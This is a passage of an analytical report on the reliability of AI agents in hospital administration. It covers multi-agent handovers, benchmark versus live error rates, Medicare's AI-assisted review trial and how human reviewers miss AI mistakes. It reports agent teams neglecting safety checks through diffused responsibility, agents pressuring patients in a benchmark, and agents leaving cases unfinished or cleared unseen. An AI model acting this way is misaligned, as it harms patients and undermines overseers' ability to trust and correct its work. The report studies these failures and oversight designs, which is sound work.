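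Repeated summaries are a particular problem. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested how well six models passed along rules that an agent had worked out for itself. Every model lost information, mostly when an agent summarized an earlier summary. A single agent that keeps condensing its own history is also summarizing summaries, so using one agent does not remove the risk entirely.

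Handovers can also fail because the agents work poorly together. In *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), researchers built a diagnostic system from the best-performing agent for each stage, and it reached only 67.7% accuracy. The agent that made the diagnosis did not handle information from unfamiliar agents well. A hospital that buys an intake agent from one vendor and a filing agent from another should test the two together, even if each scores well alone.

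### When the payer has an agent too

Chen and colleagues also paired a provider's agent with a payer's agent, both running GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness, to take 23 authorization requests to a decision. The provider's agent had passed 30.4% of the same 23 tasks when working alone, but the pass rate fell to zero when the payer's agent was added.

Stricter scoring could explain much of the fall, because a task in the paired test passed only if every check on both sides passed. GPT-5.5 had passed 32.0% of CHI-Bench's separate utilization management tasks. If each side succeeded at its own rate, independently of the other, both would succeed on about 10% of tasks, or roughly two out of 23. A run of 23 such tasks would then produce no successes about one time in ten.

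Most failed cases ended with no decision rather than a wrong one, which leaves the patient waiting with no denial to appeal. In 18 tasks, the payer's side never completed the medical director's decision. Two requests never reached the payer, and five tasks failed the final grading. These counts add up to 25, so some tasks may be counted twice. Neither agent requested a peer-to-peer call in any of the five tasks that required one.

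This test shows that a hospital cannot assume a request will be decided just because the provider and the payer have each automated their own part. The result is not evidence that a hospital would do better with one agent than with two, since a provider cannot carry out the payer's review.

### Shared blind spots

Having another agent check the work may reduce these errors, but how much it helps depends on whether the checker makes different mistakes. In Anchan and Sen's model, a checker that would otherwise catch a share q of errors catches only q(1 − r) if it has the same blind spot as the first agent with probability r. For example, a checker that would otherwise catch 90% of errors catches 45% if it has the same blind spot half the time.

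Voting among copies of one model has the same weakness. Suppose each copy gets a step wrong 5.5% of the time, and the copies err independently except on 12% of occasions, when they all give the same answer, right or wrong. Even with unlimited copies, a majority vote would be wrong about 0.7% of the time (0.12 × 5.5%). These numbers are illustrative, but the limit is a real concern for insurance rules, because if every copy misreads a rule in the same way, they will all vote for the wrong answer.

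Systems with built-in planning and checking have performed only slightly better than plain models in medical tests. Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026) tested two such systems in *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*. Manus is a commercial system that divides work among a planner, an executor and a verifier. OpenManus is an open-source counterpart, which the researchers adapted for medicine and ran on the model Llama-4.

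| Test | Llama-4 alone | OpenManus | OpenManus, best medical version | Manus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated diagnosis, exam-style cases | 51.4% | 48.1% | 60.3% | not tested |
| Simulated diagnosis, hospital records | 21.0% or 24.0% | 24.0% | 28.0% | not tested |
| Difficult medical questions | 23.2% | 30.3% | not tested | 16.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and medicine | 5.0% | 8.6% | not tested | 7.7% |

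The only statistically clear gain over Llama-4 was on difficult medical questions, where OpenManus used about 100 times as many tokens. In the exam-style diagnosis cases, the best version used nearly twelve times as many tokens as Llama-4 and took twice as long. Safeguards inside the agents filtered out 89.9% of invented statements, but such statements were still common.

The comparison tested agent systems and plain models on diagnoses and exam questions rather than office work. The agent systems also had web browsing and other tools that the plain models lacked, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of dividing the work. Still, it suggests that a hospital should ask for evidence that a planner or verifier improves results.

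### When no agent is responsible for the whole

People in groups often leave a problem for somebody else, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found similar behavior in teams of Claude agents. In their main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose a balance between the two.

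The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on another task, therefore does not reliably predict how a team will behave.

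Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it when they did. Each tended to stay within its own assignment. In a statistical analysis of the sepsis task, these three behaviors accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams. The researchers observed the behaviors rather than assigning them, so this association doesn't prove cause. On the news task, the same behaviors accounted for only 16% of the gap, and that result was not statistically clear.

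Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models but not others. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one agent responsible for meeting them, with authority to change anyone's work. A similar arrangement with an independent ethics lead worked best when teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals.

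All of this work was software development or consulting, and Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. The sepsis program concerned patients, but the agents' job was to write code. Still, the same problem could arise in a billing office. An agent that fills in a form might detect that an evaluation is out of date but leave the problem to the agent that collects evidence, which has already finished. A sensible precaution is to make one agent or staff member responsible for the whole case, with the power to stop a submission.

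### When division is worth the cost

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested single agents and four team designs in 260 combinations of model, design and task, giving every design the same tools and a matched computing budget. In financial analysis, where agents could research filings, news and other sources in parallel, an orchestrated team raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%. In a Minecraft planning task, where each step depended on the last, every team design did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. On everyday office tasks, teams did between 11% worse and 6% better than a single agent.

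Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to lose their advantage on tasks with many tools, and on tasks where a single agent already scored above about 45%. The models they tested are at least a year old, and their formula for predicting performance explained only 37% of the variation. But the pattern is discouraging for using teams in prior authorization, which involves many tools and steps that mostly have to be done in order. An agent has to know the patient's plan before it can look up the rules, and it needs the rules before it can choose the evidence.

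Anchan and Sen express the trade-off mathematically. They measure the cost of a step as the negative logarithm of its chance of success, so that costs can be added up. In the simplest version, this cost rises by λ for every token in the agent's context. Each step adds k tokens, a handover note takes up s tokens, and each handover adds a further cost h for lost information. Passing the work to a fresh agent after every step beats using a single agent when the number of steps, L, satisfies:

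L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

In their example, k is 400, s is 300, λ is 0.000005 and h is 0.02, so a handover has about a 2% chance of losing something essential. Dividing the work is then more reliable for tasks of 22 steps or more. If h is 0.05, the task must have at least 52 steps. Over a long task, handing over less often, after every four or five steps, works better because each handover risks losing something essential. If a long history does not make the model less accurate, λ is zero and no handover is worthwhile.

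The researchers tested the model on a ledger task, with agents that handed over the work every five steps. From separate measurements of the effects of long contexts and handovers, they predicted that dividing the work would be more reliable than using a single agent once a task reached about ten steps. It was more reliable at 20, 50 and 100 steps, the only lengths they tested. Because they tested only one task with one model, a hospital should use their method to estimate its own threshold rather than rely on the ten-step figure.

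The formula helps explain why the results in this section differ so much. Unrelated cases have almost nothing to hand over, so h is close to zero and a fresh session for each case is nearly always worthwhile. Within a single case, h can be large, because one requirement weakened in the handover may invalidate the whole submission. A hospital should therefore give each case its own agent, and split a case between agents only if tests on the hospital's own work show that the case is long enough to justify a handover.

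## How do results in real use compare with test results?

The error rates that companies report from live use are far lower than those in simulated tests. Hippocratic AI, whose agents talk to patients by phone, reports errors in 0.1% of calls, while the best agent in CHI-Bench failed 72% of its attempts. Most phone calls are probably easier than the work in CHI-Bench, but the two rates are also measured very differently. Testers know the right answer to every task in advance, but nobody does in live use, so an error there counts only if somebody notices it. The company also decides which cases to check and what to call an error.

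### Ten million phone calls

Hippocratic AI's Polaris system follows up with patients after a hospital stay, books appointments and answers questions about insurance benefits. More than thirty specialist models support its main model by checking for particular problems, such as an overdose or a caller who has not proved their identity. The company's own account of the fourth version, *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), describes its use in more than 10 million real patient calls.

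The paper's main safety result is a no-error rate of 99.9% "across all connected calls". The graders, who were US-licensed physicians and nurses, judged the errors in the remaining 0.1% harmless. At that rate, ten million calls would include about 10,000 with an error.

The error rate is probably lower across all connected calls than across full conversations, because many calls end early. In one of the company's kidney care programs, an introductory call raised the completion rate of later calls from 46.2% to 62.4%, so more than a third still went unfinished. A patient who hangs up after ten seconds is unlikely to receive wrong advice, but the call still counts as error-free. If half of all connected calls ended before the agent gave any advice, the error rate in the other half would be 0.2%.

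The definition of an error is also narrow. The paper's safety table labels the 99.9% "correct advice", so a call in which the agent gave sound advice but failed to book the appointment would presumably pass, even though it would not count as a safe success.

The safety table omits the number of graded calls, which matters most for the claim that no call caused harm. If graders found no harm in 3,000 calls, the rule of three would still allow up to 10,000 harmful calls in ten million. With three million graded calls, that limit would fall to about ten.

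Automated raters, which are language models trained on clinicians' judgments, score every call, and staff later review transcripts, escalation records and incident reports. These checks could catch an error that nobody noticed during the call. But a wrong answer that sounded plausible to the patient, the rater and the reviewer would count as correct. If graders catch half of all errors, the true error rate is twice the reported one. A reviewer who reads only the transcript is also unlikely to notice that the software misheard the patient. Mukherjee and colleagues report an error rate of 7.3% for medical speech recognition.

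Escalations fell from 3.40% of connected calls in June 2025, with Polaris 3, to 0.77% in August, with Polaris 4. The company counts a call as an escalation if it needs an immediate transfer to a person or a review within 24 hours. Immediate transfers alone fell from 1.22% to 0.26%. Fewer escalations save staff time, but the rate could also fall if the agent missed emergencies.

Mukherjee and colleagues report that errors by the specialist model for escalations also fell, from 0.32% to 0.07%. If these are also shares of connected calls, every escalation was necessary, and every error was a call that the agent should have escalated, then 3.72% of Polaris 3's calls and 0.84% of Polaris 4's needed a person. Polaris 3 would have missed about 9% of those calls and Polaris 4 about 8%, so the agent would have become hardly any better at recognizing them. The company's explanation is that the specialists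 now ask better follow-up questions and make fewer unnecessary transfers. If so, the improvement is real. Clinicians could check by grading a random sample of the calls that the agent did not escalate.

### Forms, bookings and phone menus

The paper's strongest evidence is on how accurately Polaris fills in forms, such as health risk assessments, from what patients say. Human experts rechecked every field on a random 2.5% of all live calls, so they could catch errors that nobody had complained about. In two periods at the end of 2025, 0.117% and 0.17% of fields needed correction.

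At least one field was wrong in 0.58% of calls in the first period and 0.44% in the second. The error rate per call fell even though the rate per field rose, so the company could truthfully report either an improvement or a decline from the same audits. In 60% of the calls with errors, the cause was speech recognition or the setup of the surrounding software, rather than the model that fills in the forms.

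In an audit of several thousand scheduling interactions, reviewers found that the agent told patients about bookings that did not exist in 0.49% of cases. With software that checks the real calendar during the call, the rate fell to 0.13%, or about one interaction in 770. A second check after the call caught the remaining errors within minutes, which gave staff time to phone the patient back. Patients therefore had better outcomes than the agent's own performance would suggest, whereas a test of the agent alone would count the errors caught after the call as failures.

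Polaris is much less reliable at getting through automated phone menus, which many calls to insurers start with. Its error rate on these menus was 18.0%, compared with 49.7% for GPT-4o. For a hospital that wants an agent to call insurers about unanswered authorization requests, the 18.0% error rate is more informative than the 99.9% figure.

### Polaris before and after launch

Polaris is one of the few systems with published results from both tests and live use. Before launch, licensed clinicians held test conversations with it and flagged anything that seemed unsafe. Specially trained nurses then reviewed the flagged conversations, and physicians decided the difficult cases.

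| | Before launch | In live use |
|---|---|---|
| Who talked to the agent | 6,527 clinicians | Patients |
| What the rate covers | Test conversations with the final version | Connected calls |
| Correct advice | 99.58% | 99.90% |
| Wrong advice with minor harm or a risk of it | 0.08% | 0.00% |

The error rate was about four times lower in live use than in the test, possibly because the test deliberately included emergencies and medication problems, while live calls include many routine or very short ones. Clinicians testing the agent also know what good advice sounds like and listen for mistakes, whereas a patient may accept a wrong answer. The test and the live calls may also have used different versions of Polaris. The test result of 99.58% matches none of the scores for the four versions in the paper's safety table, where Polaris 3 scores 99.38%. The published figures are not enough to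 separate these explanations, so they don't show that Polaris works better in practice than in tests.

The test's 306,965 conversations cover four successive versions, and the confidence interval for the last version, 99.53% to 99.63%, implies that it was tested in only roughly 60,000 of them. The test found no advice in that version that risked severe harm, but by the rule of three, 60,000 conversations can rule out only a rate above one in 20,000, or 500 such calls in ten million. The true limit is probably higher, because each clinician held about 47 conversations on average and these were not independent.

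Mukherjee and colleagues also report that human clinicians gave correct advice 81.16% of the time on tasks the paper describes as equivalent. Those clinicians did not take the same live calls, so the figure does not measure how many errors a nurse would have made on those calls.

### Chart summaries at Stanford

Stanford Medicine built ChatEHR, a platform that gives a language model access to a patient's whole chart. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform's two main uses. Clinicians can ask questions about a chart in a chat window inside the EHR. The hospital has also built seven automations, which run fixed instructions on many charts, for instance to find patients who are eligible for a transfer. Developers decide an automation's steps in advance, and in the chat a clinician decides what to do with each answer,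 so neither use involves an agent that chooses its own actions.

Stanford opened the chat to about 7,000 physicians and other practitioners in September 2025, after they had watched a training video with instructions to verify the output. Over the first three months, 1,075 trained users held 23,000 sessions, and summaries were their most common request.

Shah and colleagues took a 10% sample of sessions, broke the summaries into individual facts and compared each fact with the chart. They estimated an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary. A hallucination is a statement with no support in the chart, such as a procedure the patient never had. An inaccuracy contradicts the chart, such as a lab value of 5.0 where the chart lists 3.5.

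The combined average is 2.33 unsupported or false statements per summary. If these errors were distributed randomly across summaries, about 10% of summaries would have none (e^−2.33 ≈ 0.10). The true share is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in the harder charts.

Stanford's result comes from a more thorough search than the 0.1% for Polaris, which helps explain why it looks far worse. Shah and colleagues checked statements that no user had questioned, and they counted trivial errors as well as dangerous ones. Their rate is also per summary, and a summary can contain dozens of facts. However, their method examines only what a summary contains, so it would not detect a missing allergy.

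The hospital also lets users rate answers with a thumbs up or down. These ratings are easy to collect, but a clinician who doesn't realize a summary is wrong has no reason to give it a thumbs down.

### Medicare's trial of AI-assisted review

Medicare is the American public insurance program for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Until 2026, its traditional version required prior authorization for only a short list of services. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-state trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Doctors in those states now need advance approval for 13 types of service, including spinal injections for pain. A private company in each state reviews the requests with the help of AI. The company earns a percentage of the money Medicare saves, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement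 Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

No published evidence shows that these companies use language model agents. CMS invited them to use AI and machine learning, and it requires licensed clinicians to make every recommendation not to pay. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the program's records and obtained about 1,000 pages, but it still says little is known about the AI. WISeR's results reflect the combined effect of software, reviewers, websites and contracts, so they cannot be used to calculate an agent's error rate.

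CMS's standard is a response within three days for routine requests and one day for urgent ones, but the University of Washington's hospitals waited 15 to 20 days on average, according to the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell's *Snapshot Report*. Cantwell opposes the program, but CMS's records also show delays. One status report that EFF obtained mentions a request unanswered for 83 days. CMS also required Virtix Health, the contractor for Washington state, to submit a corrective action plan for missing the deadlines.

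CMS had sent warnings to four of the six contractors by the end of March. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that 459 cases in New Jersey were awaiting a decision letter in February, and that Arizona's contractor, Zyter, had sent no decision letters. Zyter replied that its problems were technical and had not affected the clinical review. The warnings do not show whether patients lost care they needed.

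A contractor could meet a three-day target for decisions while the patient still has no appointment, because doctors need a tracking number before they can schedule the procedure and get paid. One provider told CMS's contractor in Ohio that some cases had waited more than six weeks for a tracking number.

Errors of judgment are harder to count than delays, because a hospital knows when it sent a request but may not know why it was refused. Tahir (2026) interviewed doctors and patients for the KFF Health News article *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. An Oklahoma radiologist had documented four times that a patient had no numbness, but the denial cited numbness as the reason. An Arizona doctor requested a neck injection and received a denial about the middle of the back.

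The doctors suspect that AI invented or garbled these details. A human reviewer could make the same mistakes, and the denials don't show whether a person or AI made them. Jeremy Friese, chief executive of Humata Health, the Oklahoma contractor, said he had not heard of any AI hallucinations. When Tahir asked CMS about the suspected errors, Abe Sutton, director of the CMS center running the trial, said the agency appreciates feedback and would use it to help providers understand the process, but he did not say how often such errors occur.

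Approval rates are a poor substitute for an error rate. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) cites a Washington Post analysis of requests in Texas, where 62% were approved initially, rising to 84% after human review, compared with 92% nationally in Medicare's private plans. More than half of the requests not approved at first were therefore approved later. The software may have been wrong about these requests, but if it can only approve a request or pass it to a clinician, as CMS's rules suggest, they were escalations that worked as intended.

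Some approvals in Ohio may have involved no judgment. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the state's contractor, told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. If it did so, a high approval rate in Ohio during that period would not be evidence of the AI's quality.

Friese also told KFF Health News that Humata's system gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases in which the clinical data supports approval. This figure excludes requests whose data does not support approval, so it is not the share of all requests that get an immediate answer. If Humata's own reviewers decide whether the data supports approval, the figure also excludes requests they wrongly deny, instead of counting them against the system.

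*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarizes a better-controlled comparison that Neprash and Barnett published in JAMA in October. In the trial's first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by 7% in the six states and rose by 14% elsewhere. Use of the other services in the trial fell by 22%, compared with 4% in other states. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but never added did not change significantly, which suggests that the authorization requirement caused the drop. The effect faded in the second quarter. The study could not determine whether the patients who went without these procedures had needed them, and a program that wrongly denied care would also reduce use.

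### What published studies measure

Little research on agents in live use was published before 2026. *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research* (Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues, 2026) covers 43 studies of language model agents that plan, use tools and correct themselves, found by searching four databases up to December 7, 2025. Seventeen of these agents assisted with or automated workflows. Most of the studies took place in simulations or laboratories, and few were clinical pilots or live deployments. The studies rarely measured safety.

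Some live programs report results that don't measure errors. UC San Diego reports 4,000 completed colonoscopy calls, but that count would include any calls in which a patient received the wrong instructions. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a program of calls in English and Spanish about colon cancer screening, in which 18.2% of Spanish speakers and 7.1% of English speakers agreed to a home test. These rates are useful evidence about whom the calls reach. But agreement alone doesn't show that the agent behaved well, since it may have pressured the patient, as in CHI-Bench.

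None of the live error rates for Polaris or ChatEHR comes from a randomized trial. A clinic could run one by randomly assigning incoming requests to an agent or to its usual staff and having reviewers grade the work without knowing who did it. This would show whether the agent makes more mistakes than the people it replaces. A simulated test or an audit of the agent alone cannot show this.

### One queue, four success rates

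Counting only the cases an agent completes can make the agent look much more reliable than it is. Suppose a clinic gives an agent 1,000 authorization requests. The agent passes 300 to staff, leaves 100 unfinished and submits 600. Of those 600, 570 are correct, and the clinic has noticed only ten of the 30 errors.

| What the clinic counts as a success | Out of | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 590 submissions with no known error | 600 submissions | 98.3% |
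| 570 correct submissions | 600 submissions | 95.0% |
| 570 correct submissions | 700 requests not passed to staff | 81.4% |
| 570 correct submissions | All 1,000 requests | 57.0% |

The first rate is the easiest to produce because a dashboard can calculate it from the numbers of submissions and complaints. The second requires somebody to check the submissions. The third also requires the clinic to find the 100 unfinished requests, which may be difficult if the agent has cleared them from the worklist. These cases are the most dangerous to leave out because the patients are waiting for decisions that nobody has asked for.

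HealthAdminBench and CHI-Bench include every task in the denominator, so their scores are most comparable to the last row. But the 57% may understate the agent's performance, because passing a case to staff is sometimes the right decision. If all 300 requests that the agent passed on needed a person, it acted correctly on 870 of the 1,000. A vendor's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many cases the agent received, passed on and abandoned.

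### How tests can overstate reliability

Most simulated tests use software that works and cases that contain everything the agent needs. Zhan and colleagues' fault tests showed how much broken tools can reduce an agent's performance, and WISeR's first months suggest that such faults are common when a new system goes live. Ohio's portal was supposed to open on January 5 and was still not working a month later. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* attributes some of the delays to portal failures in Ohio and billing mismatches in Arizona, rather than to the AI. Even a perfect score for the reviewing software on sample cases would not have predicted these problems.

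Live work also includes steps that tests leave out, such as speech recognition. CHI-Bench is text-only, so it cannot show whether an agent would mishear a drug name or mistake a television in the background for the patient. In the Polaris audits, speech recognition and faulty setup caused problems in more calls than the form-filling model did.

Users also do things that testers did not anticipate. Stanford used benchmark results to help choose which models to offer in ChatEHR, but Shah and colleagues found benchmarks insufficient for monitoring the chat because no set of benchmarks can cover everything clinicians will ask. They had to analyze the logs to learn what people were using the chat for before they could measure how well it did those things.

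### How tests can understate reliability

Live systems often do narrower tasks than the agents in difficult benchmarks. For example, the insurance agency eHealth uses a voice agent to prescreen people who call about Medicare plans (Vartabedian, 2026, *A health insurance agency's journey from pilot to full-time voice AI agent*). That is a much smaller task than deciding whether to appeal a denied claim and then filing the appeal.

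Giving an agent only routine requests raises its success rate, even if the agent itself doesn't change. For example, an agent that completes 95% of routine requests and 20% of hard ones would complete 800 of 1,000 requests, or 80%, if 200 of them were hard. If staff handled those 200, the agent would complete 760 of the remaining 800, or 95%.

Giving agents only the cases they handle reliably could explain much of the gap between benchmark scores and vendors' claims. If an office gave the agent only cases like the 14 CHI-Bench tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every time, it would see far fewer failures than the agent had on the full benchmark. Such cases are hard to recognize in advance, though, because Chen and colleagues could identify the 14 tasks only after grading every run.

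Live systems also have help that many tests exclude. Polaris can transfer a call, and staff can phone a patient back about a false booking. A measure of whether patients get the right appointment should include the staff's work, but a clinic working out how many staff it still needs has to count that work separately.

Another possible reason for better results in practice is that hospitals today install agents built on newer, more capable models than those in published tests. But the evidence from real use is old too, since the Polaris audits and Stanford's estimates date from 2025.

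A hospital can narrow the gap between test results and real use by building tests from its own work. For each of its automations, Stanford keeps a set of real patient records with answers that clinicians have checked. It reruns the test whenever the underlying model changes, and adds cases when clinicians agree or disagree with the automation's output in daily use. It also periodically re-extracts some of the same patients' records and compares them with the original copies, because changes in how staff document care could make an old test score misleading even if the model stays the same.

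## Do human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes?

Many health systems rely on a person to check what an AI system writes before it reaches a patient or payer. In experiments, clinicians doing this check missed a large share of the errors.

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors a simulated inbox of 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. They planted errors in four of the drafts, either false statements or omissions that could harm the patient. For each error, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to correct it adequately, according to a summary by epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors on average failed to adequately correct two thirds of the faulty drafts.

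The doctors missed the errors 65% to 75% of the time but sent only 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, so they must have edited many of the others and left the error in. A hospital therefore can't tell how well its staff review AI drafts by counting how often they change them. The doctors' own impressions were no more reliable, since 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

The experiment had only four planted errors and 80 chances to catch one, so a different set of errors might have given a much higher or lower rate.

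### Expert readers and wrong suggestions

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The clearest estimate of this bias in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

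| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Part of the gap in accuracy between cases with correct and wrong suggestions is probably because correct suggestions helped, rather than because wrong ones misled. The review also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

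Neither experiment tested the staff who handle billing or authorizations. A clerk who compares a procedure code with the doctor's order has an easier job than a radiologist rating a mammogram, and may well catch more errors. Judging whether a patient's notes meet a payer's criteria is closer to the doctors' task. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, confident text could worsen automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly.

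### Before, during or after the action

The doctors in the message experiment had to approve each reply before it went out. A hospital can also have someone watch an agent while it works, or check a sample of its cases afterwards. These forms of review catch different errors.

| Form of review | What it can stop | What it can only discover | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | A wrong code, document or recipient | Errors in steps that needed no approval | Actions the agent never proposes |
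| Live monitoring | The rest of a run that is going wrong | The action that raised the alarm | Errors that look like normal work |
| Sampling afterwards | The same error in future cases | Errors in the sampled cases | Errors in all the other cases |

In the MRI example, an approver who notices code 72158 on the draft form can change it to 72148 before the payer sees it. Approval is most useful at this point because nobody can undo a submission. But it doesn't prevent later errors. If the portal times out and the agent resubmits the approved request, the payer receives a duplicate that the reviewer didn't approve.

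Live monitoring depends on noticing something unusual. A monitor might pause an agent that has sent the same request three times, or that has cleared 40 cases without recording a confirmation number. By then, the first few mistakes have happened. On a phone call, the patient has already heard the wrong instruction, although a nurse who joins the call can correct it. The monitor can also be software, such as Polaris's calendar check during calls.

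Reviewing a sample of an agent's completed work is the cheapest way to estimate its error rate. Staff can still correct the reversible mistakes they find, such as a wrong note in the chart, but they can't undo sending a payer another patient's records. Sampling is mainly useful for preventing later mistakes, for instance by showing that an agent misreads one payer's form.

Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, similarly separate checks within a single patient encounter from monitoring of daily operations, such as how often staff override the agent, and from longer-term surveillance for declining performance or worse results in some groups of patients. They also want explicit human approval for high-impact actions. Their article is an opinion piece, but the division is practical, because a hospital can require approval for submissions and review a sample of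 the actions it can reverse.

### Twenty errors a day

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 cases a day and gets 50 of them (5%) wrong. If staff review every case and catch 60% of the errors, 20 errors get through. In general, the number that get through is N × e × (1 − d), where N is the number of cases, e is the agent's error rate and d is the share of errors that reviewers catch. If reviewers caught about a third of the errors, as in the message experiment, about 33 would get through each day.

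Reviewers also hold up correct cases. If they wrongly question 5% of the 950 correct cases, they delay about 48 a day, more than the 30 incorrect cases they catch. An audit that counts only the errors they caught would leave out these delays.

Careful review limits how much time an agent can save. Suppose a case takes 20 minutes by hand, so 1,000 cases take 333 hours. A quick look at the agent's finished form takes five minutes and catches 30% of errors, while a full check against the chart takes 15 minutes and catches 60%. Staff redo each faulty case they find, which takes another 20 minutes.

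| Review of 1,000 cases with 50 errors | Errors found | Errors missed | Staff hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick look at every case | 15 | 35 | 245 |
| Full check of every case | 30 | 20 | 73 |
| Full check of one case in ten, afterwards | 3 | 47 | 307 |

These figures are illustrative, but they show why a vendor's estimate of time saved means little without a description of the review. Reviewers who do the full check instead of the quick look find 15 more errors but spend 172 more hours, or more than 11 hours per extra error. That may be a good use of time for errors that would delay cancer treatment, but not for an old phone number on a form.

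Doctors may spend longer editing AI-drafted replies to patients than they would spend writing the replies themselves, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). Researchers there reached this conclusion after analyzing 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they used. Many clinicians felt less burdened, but measured time savings were inconsistent.

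Some of the extra work comes from output that nobody needed. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health care professionals at a large New York health system for almost a year. They used 19.4% of the AI drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered, which gave staff more text to look through. An agent that prepares an appeal for every denied claim would create the same problem, because staff would have to review appeals of denials that weren't worth contesting.

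### Errors that leave nothing to review

A reviewer can check a statement by looking for its source in the chart. To notice an omission, the reviewer has to know what should have been there, which often means working through the case again. Omitted actions are even harder to notice, because an approval queue contains only the actions the agent proposed. In CHI-Bench, such omissions caused far more failures than invented facts did.

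Reviewers can check for omissions as a separate type of error. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in which 31 doctors used software that drafts notes from recorded visits. Doctors checked 356 of the 7,545 notes (4.7%) with a form that listed accidental omissions, accidental inclusions, hallucinations and bias separately, and rated each error's potential harm from 0 to 5. A doctor who was in the room can remember what the patient said and notice that the note leaves it out, but someone who reviews an authorization request usually has only the chart and may not have time to read all of it.

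To find actions the agent missed, it is better to start from the list of incoming cases. Ordinary software can compare the day's referrals with the confirmation numbers that payers returned and flag every referral that has neither a number nor a reason for waiting. Staff should also draw their samples from this list, because even a large sample of submitted requests can't include one that the agent failed to submit.

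### Why rare errors are easier to miss

A more accurate agent should leave fewer errors for reviewers to catch, but reviewers may become worse at catching them. Someone who has approved 200 correct forms in a row has little reason to read the next one closely.

In a related effect, people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for a target in a series of images. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The effect may differ for clinical staff, who check forms rather than images and have more training than laboratory volunteers. But the message and mammogram experiments may have overstated how often reviewers catch errors, because 22% of the drafts and 30% of the later AI suggestions were wrong,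 and reviewers of a good agent would see errors far less often.

Suppose the agent's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, and the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 60% to 20% because they check less carefully. Errors per 1,000 cases drop from 50 to ten, but missed errors drop only from 20 to eight. Patients are still better off, but reviewers now catch only two errors per 1,000 cases, down from 30, while working almost the same number of hours.

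Interviews suggest that some doctors check less than they think they should. In *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, most doctors described a policy of "trust but verify", but some admitted that they probably trusted the tool too much. One assumed that it accurately recorded visits in languages the doctor didn't speak. Others distrusted the tool and reviewed its notes so thoroughly that they felt they lost much of the time it saved. Interviews can't show how many errors either group missed.

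### What might improve detection

The simplest way to help reviewers is to show the source next to each item, for example the line in the chart that supports a diagnosis code. This can let a reviewer compare two lines instead of searching for several minutes. It does little to reveal omissions, which have no source to show, and a reviewer may take a citation as proof that somebody has already checked the item.

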